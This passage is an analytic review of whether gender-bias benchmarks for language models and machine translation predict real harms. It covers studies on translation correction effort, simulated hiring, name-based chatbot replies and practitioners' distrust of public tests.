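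Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured the effort needed to correct gender in machine translations. They had 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 high-school students) correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. For each translation, one person made sure it referred to a woman and another made sure it referred to a man. The two nearly always started from the same text, so a difference in effort could be attributed to gender. The table shows the total time for each set of 250 sentences.

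| Sentences and editors | Time for women | Time for men | Sentences changed (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies, gender stated in English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, talks, gender not stated | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender not stated | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender not stated | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 / 93 |
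| German, biographies, gender not stated | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, as in the third row, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took more than twice as long and needed about three times as much editing. (The paper's introduction says four times, but the averages in its results give 3.2.)

The top row is the most relevant to pronoun tests because the English contained a cue such as "she". It is also the only row where the starting texts differed, because Google translated a "she" version and a "he" version separately. The feminine version took 36% longer to correct. In the other rows the English did not indicate gender, and Google usually defaulted to the masculine. Most of the extra work therefore came from this default. A translator that offered both forms could avoid much of that work without getting any better at coreference.

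Savoldi and colleagues also estimated that, under one published scale, correcting about 5,600 words of Italian would cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. This price difference is a less robust result than the difference in hours, because it depends on how the translator charges. Under the published scale, the rate per word goes up when a text needs more than 10 edits per 100 words. The feminine texts averaged 10.9, so with slightly fewer edits both versions would have cost the same. If the translator charges a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for either version and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

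The study comes close to a direct test of predictive validity, because it compares an automatic bias score with the effort people spent editing the same sentences. Savoldi and colleagues calculated the bias score using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. They subtracted the BLEU score against a masculine reference from the score against a feminine one. Across sentences, this difference correlated only weakly with the difference in editing (−0.19) and in time per word (−0.18). The negative sign is expected, because a good translation has a high BLEU score and needs little editing. They conclude that automatic scores may not reliably reflect harm to users.

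That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the averages that benchmarks report. The table below compares the average gaps between men and women for the five sets that professionals edited.

| Set | Gap in BLEU | Gap in edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies, gender stated | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Italian, talks | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Italian, biographies, gender not stated | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender not stated | 11.0 | 9.1 |
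| German, biographies, gender not stated | 10.2 | 13.1 |

These two columns have a correlation of 0.87. With only five sets, that just misses statistical significance, but it suggests that a score too noisy to be reliable for one sentence might still give a fair estimate of the work involved in 250 sentences.

Savoldi and colleagues tested only one translation system, so neither correlation shows whether a bias score can identify the better product. Testing that would require scoring several systems on WinoMT, having people correct the output of each, and checking whether the systems with the best scores had the smallest difference in effort. Every sentence in the study needed a gendered translation, so ordinary text would require less extra work.

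Few studies involve people in any role. Savoldi and colleagues found 105 papers on gender in machine translation, and 24 of them involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, people only evaluated a system's output.

### Simulated hiring

Allocational harm is easier to define in hiring, where the benefit is a job or a salary. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told seven models to act as hiring managers and gave them 120 real, anonymised résumés from 24 fields. In one experiment they attached a typically male or female name to each résumé, and in a second they used a gender-neutral name followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, the models rated the candidate, decided whether to hire, and proposed a salary.

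Across all the models, women were 14.5% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé. If 50 in every 100 men got the job, about 57 in every 100 women would. The models also rated women's qualifications higher, but most offered women slightly less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, and the largest in any field was 11 cents.

The preference for women was inconsistent. With the plainest prompt and gendered names, the difference in hiring was statistically significant for only two of six models. Asking a model to give its reasons cut the absolute hiring rate by 15% to 40%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models employers would use now.

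Other studies disagree about whether models favour women or men. Gadhia and colleagues cite JobFair, a 2024 test of résumé ranking in which commercial models consistently favoured women across several industries. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of simulated decisions in which women's odds of a favourable outcome were about a third higher than men's, and another study that reported systematic discrimination against women.

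Pronoun tests would not have predicted the results of Gerszberg and colleagues. Two of the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had WinoBias gaps of 22 and 18 points in 2023. WinoBias measures job stereotypes, which would favour women in mostly female jobs and men in mostly male ones. The gaps are therefore not evidence of a general prejudice against women that would lead the models to hire fewer of them.

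A fair test of predictive validity would check whether models with larger WinoBias gaps favour women less for carpentry jobs than for nursing jobs. Gerszberg and colleagues found similar results within sectors and overall, which does not suggest such a pattern, but they did not directly compare mostly male jobs with mostly female ones.

No employer or applicant took part in their study. A real recruiter might compare several candidates at once, ask different questions or overrule the model. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an audit of a tool in use could capture some of this behavior.

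Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, where 59 programmers solved set tasks with an AI model of their choice. They found no significant gender difference in code quality. They then had language models from four providers review the code. All four approved women's code more often, by 2.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only the largest difference was significant (p = 0.04). If there were no real differences, four such tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The study also treated 1,067 reviews of 97 pieces of code as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

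### Real requests with invented names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus users had typed, most of them from late 2023, along with public collections of chats. For each prompt, they generated new replies as if the user had a typically male or typically female name. They then had another language model compare pairs of replies, without telling it which name went with which reply, and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

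Chatbots vary their replies at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot suggests engineering to 60% of men and 50% of women, and education to the rest. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the chatbot suggests engineering to the man and education to the woman 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, and the reverse 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a net rate of 10%, the same as the difference between the shares of men and women who get engineering suggestions.

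On random prompts, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model, and replies to men and women did not differ significantly in quality. Story writing produced the most stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net rate above 2% on that task. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Human raters largely agreed with the model's judgments about gender. Across four models, biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers.

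Eloundou and colleagues used real requests but invented the names and generated new replies, so these figures do not record what happened to users. They acknowledge that they cannot determine the effects of the differences between replies. No single user would see both replies in a pair, and at the time ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of that user's chats.

The study also covers a different kind of unfairness from WinoBias. If ChatGPT credited a female surgeon's work to a male colleague when summarising a letter, it might well do so whether the user was called John or Mary. Comparing the responses to the two users would then show no difference, even though ChatGPT had made the error that pronoun tests look for.

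### From a score to a harm

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* argues that a measure of unfairness should specify the harm or benefit at stake, the characteristics that should not affect it, and those that may. In its definition, a system is fair if

F(benefit | group s, d) = F(benefit | group s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit, s and s′ are groups such as women and men, and d is whatever can justify a difference, such as experience. Some studies fit this definition better than others.

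| Study | Harm or benefit | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender and WinoBias | None beyond a wrong link | Pronoun | Rest of the sentence |
| Savoldi and colleagues | Time and editing effort | Gender of the person described | English text, apart from gender cues |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Simulated job and salary | Name or pronouns | Résumé |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Stereotyped reply, as judged by a model | User's name | Request |

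Tests with WinoMT show that machine translation systems often give a worker the wrong gender even when a pronoun indicates the right one. Savoldi and colleagues found that references to women take longer to correct than references to men. Researchers have not measured whether systems with better WinoMT scores reduce this extra correction time.

Outside translation, the evidence is thinner. A coreference error in a reference letter could plausibly keep a woman from getting an interview, but none of these studies followed such an error through to a decision or measured whether stereotyped output changes what people believe. Kappl cites psychological research in which children were more confident about pursuing non-traditional careers when job titles named both men and women, as in the German for "firemen and firewomen". This suggests that wording can matter, but it does not show how much effect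 translation errors have.

### What practitioners do with public tests

Companies still publish bias scores for new models, but they often report only BBQ accuracy, which Desai and colleagues criticised. People who test products inside companies seem to trust public benchmarks less.

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on language models, most of them at large technology companies or AI start-ups. All 12 had decided against using at least one public test because they doubted its validity or because it did not suit their product. One, for example, needed workplace scenarios, but the available tests covered ordinary chat. Five said they could not use any public test, and no more than two of the 12 used any one test. Many had built their own tests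 from company data.

Several practitioners lost confidence in the test items after reading them. One examined a dataset for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Half of the group were uncomfortable ever using public benchmarks because of possible contamination.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are, and Harvey and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The interviewers also asked about a prepared list of qualities that included validity and reliability, and their team included Blodgett and Wallach, who had already published criticisms of such tests. This may have encouraged some of the complaints. But nobody reported rejecting a test for being unreliable, even though reliability was on the list. Harvey and colleagues suspect that practitioners usually rule a test out for other reasons before they check its reliability.

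Some practitioners also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. Others did not know what to do with a result. One said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when that number becomes a problem. To decide whether a 10-point WinoBias gap is a problem for a translation product, a company would need to know how much extra correction the gap causes, and the published studies do not provide that figure.
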